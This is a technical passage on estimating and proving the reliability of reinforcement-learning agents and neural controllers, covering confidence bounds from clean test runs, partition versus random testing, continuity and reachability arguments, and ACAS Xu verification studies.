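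The 99 percent confidence level means that if testers used this procedure on many systems, at least 99 percent of the bounds would lie above the true failure rates. To state the probability that one particular system is good enough, testers also need a prior, a distribution of belief about the failure rate before testing. With a prior that makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, Littlewood and Wright need 4,602 passes, one fewer than the confidence bound requires. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for other priors. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating a system that has passed as if its failure rate were 1 in 1,000. There is still a 1 percent chance that the rate is higher, and the analysis doesn't show how much higher.

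The bound remains valid if the testers use proportional sampling, which is never less likely than random testing to detect a failure. Any failure rate that makes *n* random passes less probable than α therefore also makes *n* proportional passes less probable than α. But the partition doesn't lower the bound, because the two methods are equally likely to detect a failure when every cell has the same failure rate, and the testers cannot rule that out.

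Hamlet and Taylor use the bound to show how little a typical partition test proves. For 99 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs, it has to pass about 4.6 million tests drawn from the operational distribution. One passing test in each of 100 cells gives high confidence only in a failure rate below about 1 in 25. (They assume that the partition test is about as good as 100 random tests. The formula then gives 1 in 22 at 99 percent confidence and 1 in 34 at 95 percent.)

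They considered random testing on that scale impractical unless a machine could judge the results. In simulated reinforcement-learning tasks, a few lines of code can usually do this. Lin and colleagues needed about 0.03 seconds per random test on Cart Pole, so 4.6 million tests would take about 40 hours on one computer. For their Humanoid robot, the same number would take about 17 days. The bound would still apply only to the distribution in the simulator, which may differ from the distribution in use.

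### The Cart Pole agent with a clean record

The Cart Pole agent that failed 226 of 100,000 random tests would probably pass a suite of 81 tests, one chosen at random from each of 81 equal cells. The testers could then report a failure rate below 3.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. That limit is 16 times the rate measured in the 100,000 tests. An agent that failed in 2 percent of episodes, spread evenly across the cells, would pass the suite about one time in five.

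The 100,000 tests with 226 failures are much better evidence of a low failure rate than the clean suite, so ranking test reports by number of failures would put the weaker one first. At the same confidence, the 100,000 tests rule out failure rates above about 0.25 percent, which is one-fourteenth of the clean suite's limit.

Passing a more demanding test also requires an agent with a failure rate well below the target. To show a failure rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, testers need 299 passes in a row. The Cart Pole agent's failure rate is less than a quarter of that limit, but it would pass all 299 tests only about half the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing them all, an agent needs a failure rate of about 0.035 percent.

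### Limits for each cell

All these bounds assume that the tests follow the operational distribution, either at random or in proportion. A suite with one test per cell usually doesn't. In that case the testers can work out a limit for each cell and add the limits up:

θ ≤ Σ *pᵢuᵢ*, where *uᵢ* = 1 − α^(1/*nᵢ*).

Here *pᵢ* is the share of real episodes that start in cell *i*, and *nᵢ* is the number of passes there. In an untested cell, *uᵢ* is 1, because without tests, every episode from that cell might fail. The sum is valid because, if θ exceeded it, at least one tested cell would have a failure rate above its limit, and the tests in that cell alone would all pass with probability less than α.

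With a single test in a cell, *uᵢ* is 1 − α, or 0.95. One pass in a cell with share *p* therefore cannot rule out, at 95 percent confidence, failures in up to 0.95*p* of all episodes. This limit is 1.2 percent for one of 81 equal cells and 85.5 percent for a central cell that supplies 90 percent of real starts. In the second case, complete coverage with 81 passes cannot rule out an agent that fails in 85.5 percent of real episodes. Passing 81 tests drawn from real use would lower the limit to 3.6 percent.

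The upper limit on the failure rate cannot fall below the untested cells' combined share of real episodes, however many tests the other cells receive. If a suite misses a tenth of the cells, but those cells account for only 2 percent of real episodes, the limit is at least 2 percent.

Adding up separate limits is cautious to the point of waste. For one test in each of 81 equal cells, the sum is 0.95, although the pooled bound is 0.036. The reason is that the sum lets every cell be as bad as its own tests allow, all at the same time, and an agent that bad would almost certainly have failed somewhere. Bishop and Povyakalo consider only combinations of cell failure rates that give the whole clean result a probability of at least α, and look for the combination with the highest overall failure rate. A slightly cautious approximation is

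θ ≤ max(*pᵢ*/*nᵢ*) × ln(1/α).

If the tests are proportional to use, every ratio *pᵢ*/*nᵢ* is 1/*n* and the ordinary bound returns. Otherwise the cell with the fewest tests relative to its use determines the result by itself. (The approximation needs at least a few tests in that cell, about five for 99 percent confidence. With fewer it can be far too pessimistic.)

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 passed tests across five classes of emergency. The rarest class has six tests and is expected to make up 0.2 percent of emergencies. If the expected shares are right, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the rarest class actually makes up 10.2 percent of emergencies, the bound rises to 4 percent. Running 300 extra tests in that class beforehand would have kept the bound to 0.22 percent, so a small number of extra tests in rare classes can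 limit how much the bound rises when the expected shares are wrong.

Testing an agent on uniformly sampled starts could understate the upper limit on its failure rate if real starts are distributed differently. If an agent passes all 100 tests in each of the 81 Cart Pole cells and real starts are also uniform, its failure rate is below 0.037 percent at 95 percent confidence. If 90 percent of real starts fall in the central cell, that limit rises to 2.7 percent, and the 8,100 tests give no tighter a limit than 111 passed tests drawn from real use.

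Tests drawn at random from real use can bound the overall failure rate without reaching every cell. With 90 percent of starts in the central cell, the cells that 500 such tests miss would keep the cell-by-cell limit at 5.4 percent or higher. The ordinary bound for 500 random passes is still 0.6 percent, and it is valid as long as the testers choose the method before they see the results. If failures in the missed cells made up much more than 0.6 percent of all episodes, the random tests would probably have hit one.

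### "Divide and founder"

Operational distributions are hard to obtain, and Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, doubted that they were always meaningful. For example, uniformly random numbers look nothing like the signals a radar program will receive. In a large program, every input may be a special case, so good behaviour on common inputs is little evidence of good behaviour on rare ones. Hamlet proposed estimating the probability that a program contains no failures, regardless of how people use it. Hamlet and Taylor corrected an error in the calculation and used the corrected version, which they called the defect-rate model, to compare partition testing with random testing again.

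The model adapts a result from Leslie Valiant's theory of machine learning. Each test is a draw from a space containing *K* kinds of successful execution, and none of *N* draws turns up a failure. For confidence *e* that unseen failures occupy less than a fraction *p* of the space, *N* has to be large enough that

Σ C(*N*, *s*) *p*^*s* (1 − *p*)^(*N*−*s*) ≤ 1 − *e*,

where the sum runs from *s* = 0 to *K* − 1 and C(*N*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* draws out of *N*. With *K* = 1 only the first term is left, and the condition is the ordinary one, (1 − *p*)^*N* ≤ 1 − *e*. A larger *K* requires more tests.

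Suppose the inputs are divided into *L* cells, and the probability that a failure is hidden anywhere must be at most *h*. If each cell hides one with probability *p*, then *h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*, so *p* has to be about *h*/*L*. With 20 cells and *h* = 0.001, *p* has to be about 0.00005. Showing this at 90 percent confidence takes about 46,000 tests per cell, or 920,000 in total. Random testing of the whole space takes 48,300, even with *K* set to 40, the highest value that 20 cells allow. By these formulas, partition testing needs about 19 times as many tests. (Hamlet and Taylor report 38 times, apparently a factor-of-two error.) They found that partition testing did better than random testing only when they lowered the required confidence to about 1 percent. They called it a "divide and founder" strategy because it turns one problem into *L* harder ones.

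They also considered the theory more questionable than the ordinary theory of failure rates. Labelling each success or failure with the cell it came from seems arbitrary, yet it changes the answer. The model also treats tests as independent draws from all possible executions, but testers can choose only inputs, and inputs produce some executions easily and others hardly ever.

Showing that the overall failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 passing tests. Showing the same for each of 81 cells separately takes 299 passing tests in every cell, or 24,219 in total. If every cell's failure rate is below 1 percent, so is the overall rate, whatever share of real episodes starts in each cell. Testers who don't know those shares can therefore still show that the overall rate is below 1 percent by running 81 times as many tests. On Cart Pole, at the speed of Lin and colleagues, the 24,219 tests would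 take about 12 minutes. On Humanoid, which has at least 10¹⁴ cells, testing every cell this way is infeasible.

### Better estimates and weighted costs

Partitions are more useful once some tests fail and the testers want to estimate the failure rate instead of only limiting it. In stratified sampling, a standard method in opinion polling, the testers calculate the proportion of failures in each cell and average these proportions using the shares *pᵢ*. With *n* random tests, the variance of the estimated failure rate is θ(1 − θ)/*n*. With proportional sampling it is

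[θ(1 − θ) − Σ *pᵢ*(θᵢ − θ)²]/*n*.

The reduction in variance depends on how much the failure rates differ between cells. It would be zero if the Cart Pole agent's failures were spread evenly across the 81 equal cells, and 18 percent if they were all in one cell. In that second case, testers who knew which cell contained the failures could put half their tests there and reduce the variance about fiftyfold, because the other cells would contribute no variance.

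This does not help when the suite has no failures. The estimated failure rate and its estimated variance are then both zero, and a careless reader could mistake the zero variance for certainty. Stratification also does not necessarily give tighter confidence limits. *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* covers tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to see whether a system tolerates them. The Bayesian limits for stratified samples were much less conservative than the frequentist ones, but still more conservative than limits for simple random samples.

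Cells also let testers account for the severity of failures. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, extended an older reliability model to include the cost of errors and compared upper confidence bounds on cost for random and partition testing. If a failure in cell *i* has cost *cᵢ*, the expected cost per episode is Σ *pᵢcᵢ*θᵢ. The approximate bound above then applies with *pᵢcᵢ* in place of *pᵢ*, and the best allocation gives each cell tests in proportion to *pᵢcᵢ*.

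Suppose that 1 percent of episodes start near people, and that a failure there does 50 units of harm, compared with 1 unit elsewhere. If the agent passes 3,000 tests distributed in proportion to use, only 30 of them are near people, and the 95 percent upper limit on expected harm is 0.048 units per episode. If about 1,000 of the 3,000 passed tests are near people instead, the limit falls to 0.0015. This is probably the strongest reason to give rare cells more than their proportional share of tests, but it depends on a sensible judgment of how harmful the failures are.

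### The failure rate after repairs

Testers normally fix the failures they find, so users experience the failure rate that remains after the repairs. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by this remaining rate. It distinguishes "operational testing", which draws tests from real use, from "debug testing", which looks for failures and may use cells to find them. In the paper's model, each repair removes a whole failure region and creates no new failures.

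In one example, a program fails in 1.5 percent of runs. One large failure region accounts for 1 percentage point and five small ones for 0.1 each. The debug testers run one test in each of six cells, and each cell contains one region. A test has a 50 percent chance of hitting the region in its cell if that region is small, and a 1 percent chance if it is large. The debug testers find at least one failure 97 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for six operational tests. But to bring the failure rate down to 1 percent or less, they must find either the large region or all five small ones. They do this 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent for the operational testers.

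Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In an example with 20 failure regions, debug testing left a failure rate of 0.23 percent after 400 tests, slightly lower than the 0.25 percent left by operational testing. After 10,000 tests, debug testing left 0.19 percent and operational testing left 0.07 percent, because the debug tests kept missing the small regions. Frankl and colleagues accept that debug testing may be the only way to improve a system that already fails very rarely, but they add that it cannot show how reliable the system has become, so a separate operational test is still necessary.

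### Cells that no test has reached

The cell-by-cell limit cannot fall below the combined share of the untested cells, which testers seldom know. They can use the Good–Turing method to estimate this share from the tests as *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of cells that exactly one of the *n* tests reached. A cell reached only once was nearly missed, so many such cells suggest that the tests missed many others.

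In the example with 90 percent of starts in the central cell, 500 random tests should leave about 27 cells with exactly one test. The estimate is 27/500, or 5.4 percent, which agrees with the true share of the unreached cells. Coverage is only 47 percent, yet the cells the tests reached supply almost 95 percent of real starts. This second figure is far more informative about use, and testers can calculate it without knowing how many cells exist. (Developers of automated vehicles have the same problem with types of traffic situation that nobody has recorded yet.)

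In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) takes such methods from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. A test corresponds to a captured animal, and the program path it follows or the crash it causes corresponds to a species. If every kind of failure would count as a new species and no failure has occurred yet, the probability that the next test fails is at most the probability that it finds a new species. Böhme therefore proposes an estimate of the probability of finding a new species as a measure of the remaining risk.

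For an agent tested on a grid, the argument works only if the cells are homogeneous, because a failure in a cell that already contains a pass is not a new species and the estimate does not cover it. Even then, *f*₁/*n* is an estimate, not a confidence bound. In the example above, its value of 5.4 percent is also a looser limit on the failure rate than the 0.6 percent that follows from 500 random passes.

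The method also assumes that earlier results don't affect the choice of later tests, but many fuzzers concentrate on inputs that led somewhere new. A fuzzer that has just reached an unexplored region may discover new cells faster than before, in which case the estimate is too low. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer that adapts in this way, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of tests grew. But Böhme estimated the chance that the fuzzer's next test would find something new, and a fuzzer's tests need not resemble real use.

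### Episodes, not steps

Each pass counted in these formulas has to come from an independent test, which for a reinforcement-learning agent means a whole episode. The states within an episode depend on each other, since each push on the cart affects everything that follows. Frankl and colleagues treat a whole sequence of inputs, starting from a reset, as one test of an interactive program. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, suggest that a single trip can be the unit when assessing an automated vehicle.

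The 81 Cart Pole episodes contain 40,500 steps. Counting each step as a test would give an upper bound of 0.0074 percent on the failure rate per step. Over 500 steps, this comes to 3.6 percent per episode, the same bound that the 81 episodes give directly. Extending the per-step bound to longer episodes can be badly misleading. For episodes of 1,000 steps, it gives a bound of 7.1 percent, but an agent might let the cart drift 0.003 units per step away from the centre. After 500 steps, the cart would be 1.5 units out and the episode would pass, but at around step 800 the cart would cross the limit of 2.4 units, and every longer episode would fail.

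The bounds have a similar problem with visited-state coverage. Bishop and Povyakalo extend their formula to sections of a program that run many times in one execution by replacing *pᵢ* with the average number of times section *i* runs. To apply this to an agent, a tester would have to treat each cell the agent passes through as a section with its own probability of failure on every visit. But a pole that falls at step 300 may fall because of a push at step 250, in a different cell.

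Whole episodes can be dependent too. A robot's motors warm up from one run to the next, and an agent with a memory may carry it into the next episode if nobody resets it. Running all tests under one random seed, as Lin and colleagues did, can have a similar effect in an environment with chance events, such as gusts of wind. Every episode then has the same gusts, and the bound holds only for those. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and still derive a conservative bound from tests without failures.

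### Retrained agents and reused tests

After a failure, developers usually retrain the agent, so the earlier passes only tested the old policy. Littlewood and Wright studied the equivalent problem for repaired software. They found that the common rule of ignoring past results and requiring the full 4,602 passes again is not always cautious, because an early failure is evidence of a higher failure rate. Under their uniform prior, a failure on the first test raises the requirement to 6,634 further passes, and a failure on the thousandth raises it to 5,635. If the first failure comes after test 2,033, the requirement drops below 4,602.

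That reduction relies on counting passes from before the repair, and Littlewood and Wright leave aside the possibility that a repair introduces a serious new fault. Retraining a neural network can change its actions in any situation, so counting the earlier passes is hard to justify. A cautious assessor could require 4,602 new passes or the number from Littlewood and Wright's rule, whichever is larger.

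Evidence about the old policy carries over to the new one only if there is reason to believe that the new policy is no worse. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* derives bounds on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for this case, in which two systems have both run without failure and there is evidence that the second is at least as reliable as the first. A higher average reward is weak evidence that the new policy is at least as reliable. In Cart Pole, as Lin and colleagues point out, every successful episode earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't measure how close an agent came to failing.

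A clean result is also weaker evidence when it follows repeated attempts. Littlewood and Wright note that a system given the same test repeatedly will eventually pass, however unreliable it is. Training produces many versions of a policy, so developers can easily keep testing until one passes without meaning to. A version that fails in 5 percent of episodes passes 81 random tests only 1.6 percent of the time. If developers test 100 equally bad versions, and their results are independent, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one passes. The bound of 3.6 percent would be false for that version, and readers could not tell this from a report that left out the other 99.

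The same tests lose their value as evidence if developers use them to guide repairs. Hamlet and Taylor see no reason to think that a set of tests has any further significance once the faults it exposed are fixed. If developers keep training the agent on the failed starts until all 81 pass, a clean result is almost certain, whatever happens elsewhere in the cells. Its probability is therefore no longer (1 − θ)ⁿ, and it gives no bound on θ. Developers can keep the grid, but they need to draw new random starts within its cells after training has ended, which is impossible if the suite always tests the midpoint of each cell.

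## When one test or proof can stand for a whole cell

Under the statistical bounds, a pass makes a high failure rate in its cell less plausible, but a start right next to the tested one may still fail. One pass can stand for the whole cell only if the cell is homogeneous, meaning that its starts all pass or all fail. Testers therefore need a reason to believe the cell is homogeneous that doesn't depend on testing every start in it.

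### Why a perfect partition is already a proof

Hamlet and Taylor show how to construct, in principle, a partition whose cells are all homogeneous. Group a program's inputs by the output the program gives, then group them again by the output its specification requires, and combine the two groupings. Each cell now contains the inputs with one particular pair of actual and required outputs. If the two outputs match, every input in the cell passes. If they differ, every input fails. (Inputs for which the program should give an output but doesn't form a group of their own.)

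Their theorem is that the program is correct if and only if it passes a test on one input from each of these cells that isn't empty. If the program is wrong for some input, that input lies in a cell where the outputs differ, so the test from that cell fails.

Hamlet and Taylor call the partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing", because the tester has to know which cells are empty. In their example, a program takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle. A tester can easily check that the program labels an equilateral triangle correctly. To complete the test, the tester must also find an isosceles triangle that the program calls equilateral, or establish that there isn't one. Ruling out every such mislabelling proves the program correct, and the tests add nothing to that proof.

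For Cart Pole, the construction gives two cells, one containing the starts from which the agent passes and the other containing the starts from which it fails. Both are perfectly homogeneous. But a tester who has never found a start in the failing cell hasn't shown that the cell is empty.

The idea of a homogeneous cell is older than this theorem. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) called the property "reliability" and wanted tests that give confidence in a program. Weyuker and Ostrand called such cells "revealing" and were more interested in finding faults. In their approach, a tester designs a cell so that any test in it will expose a particular fault if the fault exists. This aim is more modest and sometimes achievable. For example, a Cart Pole agent with its left and right outputs swapped would drop the pole from almost any starting state, so one passing test rules that fault out. It does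 not rule out faults that nobody thought of, which are the main concern with a neural network.

Testers can also look for natural boundaries in the environment's code. *Symbolic State Partitioning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Varshosaz and colleagues, 2024) puts two states in the same cell if the program that simulates the environment follows the same path for both. These cells were designed to help an agent learn, and they leave a gap when used for testing. The agent's network is not part of that program, so it can still output different actions for two states in the same cell.

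### The continuity argument

A more promising reason to generalise from one test is that similar starts often lead to similar episodes. To use this, the tester needs to measure a safety margin instead of recording only a pass or fail. For Cart Pole, the margin could be the smallest fraction of the angle or position limit left unused at any time in the episode. A margin of 0.25 means that, at the worst moment, the pole or the cart reached three-quarters of its limit, and a margin of zero or less means failure.

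Write *m*(*x*) for the margin from start *x*, and suppose that it changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between starts:

|*m*(*x*) − *m*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *y*).

Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant. Measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, and let a cell with centre *c* have half-width *r*. Every start *x* in the cell is then within *r* of the centre, so

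*m*(*x*) ≥ *m*(*c*) − *Lr*.

If the test at the centre has a margin greater than *Lr*, no start in the cell can fail. Testing the centre was useless for the statistical bounds, but it is the best choice here because the centre minimises the distance to the furthest point in the cell. If the margin is smaller than *Lr*, the cell may still be safe, but the tester has to split it and test the pieces.

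To count the cells, we rescale each starting range to run from −1 to 1. With *k* equal bins per dimension, *r* is 1/*k*, and the tests show that the whole space is safe if every centre has a margin above *L*/*k*. The table includes the running time for Cart Pole, based on the 0.03 seconds per test that Lin and colleagues needed.

| Margin needed at every centre | Cells in 4 dimensions (Cart Pole) | Time for Cart Pole | Cells in 47 dimensions (Humanoid) |
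|---|---|---|---|
| *L*/2 | 16 | half a second | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| *L*/10 | 10,000 | 5 minutes | 10⁴⁷ |
| *L*/100 | 10⁸ | 35 days | 10⁹⁴ |
| *L*/1,000 | 10¹² | 950 years | 10¹⁴¹ |

The number of cells needed also depends on how the tester measures distance. If *L* limits the change per unit of straight-line distance, the corners of a cell are √*d* half-widths from its centre. Cart Pole then needs twice as many bins per dimension, and so 16 times as many cells. Humanoid needs 6.9 times as many bins per dimension, which multiplies the number of cells by about 10³⁹. Splitting only the cells with small margins can save a lot of work if the dangerous starts are all in one area, but with 47 dimensions the tester has little hope of examining even that area finely.

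The tester also needs a value for *L*. The steepest change between two tested starts gives only a lower bound, because the change could be steeper between starts that nobody tested. The conclusion is a proof only if *L* is guaranteed, which requires analyzing the agent and its environment.

### Why the constant grows, or does not exist

Suppose that one step of pushing and moving can increase the difference between two episodes by at most 2 percent. Over 500 steps, the difference can grow by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. If *L* is 20,000 and the margins are around 0.1, Cart Pole needs 200,000 bins per dimension, or 1.6 × 10²¹ cells. The proof needs a growth factor per step that holds for every pair of neighbouring states the agent could reach. That factor can easily be above 1, even though a good controller usually shrinks small differences by steering every start towards the same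 upright position.

Yoon and Kim (2026) reach the same condition for a different problem in *Finite Reliability Representations*. They want cells within which the long-term reward available from each action varies by at most ε, so that an agent can safely treat each cell as one situation. Cells no wider than ε/*L* are enough, and their proof gives a finite *L* if γβ < 1, where β is the factor by which differences can grow in one step and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the condition allows differences to grow by up to 1 percent per step. A safety requirement normally has no discount, because dropping the pole at step 400 is as bad as dropping it at step 4. With no discount, γ = 1, so the condition requires differences to shrink at every step.

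Discrete actions cause a worse problem. The Cart Pole agent can only push left or right, so there is a boundary somewhere between the states where it pushes left and those where it pushes right. Two starts on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Yet after one step in the standard version of the task, their cart velocities differ by about 0.39, nearly two-thirds of the whole range of starting velocities that Lin and colleagues used. No finite *L* holds across the boundary. The agent may well correct the difference within a few steps, but continuity alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

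Contacts have the same effect on a walking robot. A foot's velocity changes almost instantly when it hits the ground, and episodes differ greatly depending on whether a foot just clears an obstacle or just catches it. The argument could still apply to a cell if every start in it produces the same actions and contacts in the same order, but the tester would have to prove that first.

### Simulating with a bound on divergence

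Engineers who have the equations of motion can calculate how far episodes diverge in each cell separately, which is much less wasteful than one *L* for the whole space. For a given cell they proceed as follows:

1. Simulate an episode from the centre of the cell.
2. For every moment of the episode, calculate the furthest that any other episode from this cell could be from the simulated one. The result is a tube around the simulated path.
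3. If the tube never touches an unsafe state, the whole cell is safe.
4. If the simulated episode itself fails, record a real failure.
5. Otherwise, split the cell and repeat the procedure on each piece.

Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, discuss giving each tested driving scenario a neighbourhood, or "coverage volume", for which the test counts. This would give coverage a physical meaning, because full coverage would mean that every unit of volume has at least one safe result. But they introduce this as something to "optimistically assume", because there is no agreed way to work out how large a road scenario's neighbourhood should be.

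*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) applied a related method to ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. The method combines a simulation that encloses every possible trajectory from a cell with an analysis that encloses every output the neural network could give. The paper reports sound guarantees for the system but not a complete proof of safety. When the method could not prove a cell safe, it cut the cell in half along every dimension, which turns a four-dimensional cell into 16 smaller ones. The paper suggests cutting only along the variable with the most influence, which would produce two.

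The proof covers the real system only if the engineers know a limit on how wrong their model's equations can be. They can then widen the tube by that amount, and the proof still holds. Without such a limit, they have proved something only about the simulator, and their evidence about the real system is a collection of simulated tests.

### Checking a collision-avoidance network cell by cell

ACAS Xu is part of the ACAS X family of systems. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the outcomes, and stored the results in a huge table. Researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. The networks didn't learn by trial and error, but once trained, they map situations to actions as a reinforcement-learning policy does.

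*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) avoids the problem of discrete actions in such a network by not requiring a cell to be homogeneous. A program called ReluVal calculates which advisories the network could give anywhere in the cell, and Julian and Kochenderfer assume that the aircraft might get any of them at any point in it. They start with every cell in which an encounter can begin. For each cell and each possible advisory, they calculate where the two aircraft could be one second later and record all the cells that this region touches. They repeat this until a near midair collision (the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

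They tested this on two simplified systems of their own, modelled on early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, needed 653,600 cells and 5.5 hours of processor time. HorizontalCAS, which advises them to turn, needed 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries to ReluVal, which took 227 hours of processor time. Both proofs succeeded. They cover all future time, which no number of passed simulations could do, because once the reachable set stops changing it can never grow to include a collision. However, the networks were small, with only three continuous inputs each.

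The proofs also needed narrower assumptions than the ones the systems were designed for. The VerticalCAS table allows for another aircraft that accelerates up or down by as much as an eighth of gravity, but the proof covers only aircraft that fly level. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed the assumptions until the proofs failed:

- **Climb and descent:** The VerticalCAS proof still worked when the pilot's acceleration was up to 5 feet per second squared away from the expected value, but not at 6.
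- **Slow pilots:** With a delay of three seconds, VerticalCAS could keep reversing its advice until the aircraft came too close. A rule against repeated reversals fixed this.
- **Turns:** A slight uncertainty in the turn rates was enough to break the HorizontalCAS proof. Retrained networks that gave more alerts could tolerate 0.2 degrees per second.
- **Sensor error:** With position errors of up to 5 percent, the ReluVal calculations took about a hundred times as long, and the HorizontalCAS proof failed.

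A proof can fail even if the aircraft would never collide, because the method includes combinations of advisories and movements that may never occur together. Smaller cells might remove them. If the flight model is wrong, the proof that no collision is reachable no longer applies. The list of possible advisories in each cell remains correct because it depends only on the network, so engineers can reuse it with a better flight model.

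Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, made the cells homogeneous by changing the system to round the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. Every state in a cell then gets the same advice for a given previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. One run of the network for each combination of those two values can therefore stand for the whole cell, at least for the choice of action.

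They worked backwards from the collisions. For each group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the rounded system would have given the necessary command. They repeated this until no earlier states were left, which means the collision cannot happen, or until they reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where encounters begin. When they found a path to a collision, they made the grid finer and checked whether the original system would also collide.

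Bak and Tran found collisions even when the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every command instantly and the other aircraft flew in a straight line. So these networks can't be proved safe under all their intended operating conditions. Julian and Kochenderfer mention earlier simulations in which a network version of the table performed as well as the original. The two findings are compatible, since simulations measure how a system usually performs and Bak and Tran were looking for any collision at all. But anyone who relied on those simulations alone to argue that the networks were safe would have missed the problem.

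Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when they put stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed. Such a proof applies to the original network only if the operator also installs the rounding. It would also have to be extended to cover real pilots, noisy sensors and aircraft that turn.

### Part-X and estimated margins

ReluVal needs access to the network, and the reachability calculation needs equations of motion. Many testers have only a simulator they can run. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this case. It requires a deterministic system and a safety margin for each run, and it draws the partition during testing.

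Part-X starts with the whole space as one region and runs a first set of tests spread across it. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin at untested points from nearby results and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It runs further tests at the points where the model predicts the margin could be lowest. Part-X classifies a region as safe if the low end of the predicted range is above zero throughout the region, and as failing if the high end is below zero throughout. Otherwise it cuts the region into equal pieces along a randomly chosen dimension and fits a new model to each.

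Part-X still runs some tests in classified regions, mostly where the model gives failure the highest probability, and withdraws a classification if new results contradict it. Testing ends when the budget runs out or the remaining regions are too small to split. Part-X then maps the safe, failing and undecided regions and estimates how much of the space fails. Each region has its own model, so the margin can jump from one region to the next, and the method handles discontinuities better than a single *L* does.

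Part-X's guarantee is a probabilistic limit on the volume it classifies wrongly, and it assumes that the parameters of each Gaussian process are known. Those parameters include how quickly the similarity between two points fades with distance, which is essentially what *L* provides in the continuity argument. In practice, the method estimates them from the tests. A narrow pocket of failures between the tested points would not affect the estimates, and the model could classify that pocket as safe with high confidence.

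The limit is also loose. For a region with *n* tests and confidence 1 − α, Pedrielli and colleagues limit the error rate to

[ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln *n* + 1]/*n*,

where *P* is a probability taken from the Gaussian process. For 100 tests at 95 percent confidence this is at least 13 percent, while 100 random passes would limit the failure rate in the region to 3 percent. The formula comes from a general theorem about learning from independent samples, and Part-X deliberately chooses many of its tests on the basis of earlier ones, so it isn't clear that the theorem applies. The map of regions seems more useful than the guarantee, especially to engineers who want to know where to look next.

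Pedrielli and colleagues demonstrate Part-X on standard mathematical test functions and a benchmark model of an F-16 fighter aircraft. Part-X can also take a finished test suite from another tool and work out which regions those tests are enough to classify, which is more informative than the share of cells they reached. It doesn't use the equations of motion, so testers can run it with real hardware connected to the simulation. If the simulation is wrong, however, the real failures may be in different places from those on the map. The percentages are shares of volume, so they don't measure how often an operator will meet the failing regions.

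### Testing only the decisions that matter

An agent can be safe without behaving well everywhere, because in many states it can take any action and still have time to avoid the danger. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use this to prove an agent safe after checking only a fraction of its decisions.

The method needs a complete model of the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists every state, the actions available in it, and the probability of each next state. It uses this model to calculate two estimates, for every state, of the probability that the agent stays safe from there. The optimistic estimate assumes the agent makes the best possible choice in every state not yet checked, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the worst. If the pessimistic estimate meets the safety target, the agent is safe from that state whatever it does in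 the unchecked ones, and if even the optimistic estimate is below the target, the agent is unsafe.

States between these two cases need more testing. The method ranks each state by the difference between the optimistic estimates for its best and worst actions. It then checks which action the agent chooses in the highest-ranked states and deletes the other actions in those states from the model. This brings both estimates closer together, and the process repeats. Each test is a single decision rather than a whole episode, and the method uses the model to work out the consequences.

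Pranger and colleagues tested an agent in a small grid world with lava and slippery tiles, using a model with 196 states. By checking the agent's decision in 33 of them, they proved that it was safe starting from 145 states and unsafe starting from the other 51. When they chose states at random, they had to check nearly all 196 to get the same result. So few checks can be enough because once the agent is known to turn away wherever a wrong move could be fatal, its behaviour further from the lava doesn't affect whether it is safe. The 33 tests cover only 17 percent of the states but establish whether the agent is safe from every state, which ordinary tests may not do even with full coverage.

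The largest case with a full guarantee was a drone flying between buildings in wind, with 25,517 states and a safety target of 95 percent. The drone's policies came from a method designed for safety, but the analysis still found states from which the policy missed the target although a safe choice existed. There were 15 such states at the second-highest wind setting and 775 at the highest. The 15 states are 0.06 percent of the total, so a small random test suite could easily have missed them.

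For the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar important states into clusters and tested a fifth of each. If all the tests in a cluster passed, they counted the whole cluster as safe. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. But passing the tests doesn't prove that a cluster is safe, because a cluster is a cell that the testers only assume to be homogeneous. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe, five random tests will miss it 80 percent of the time.

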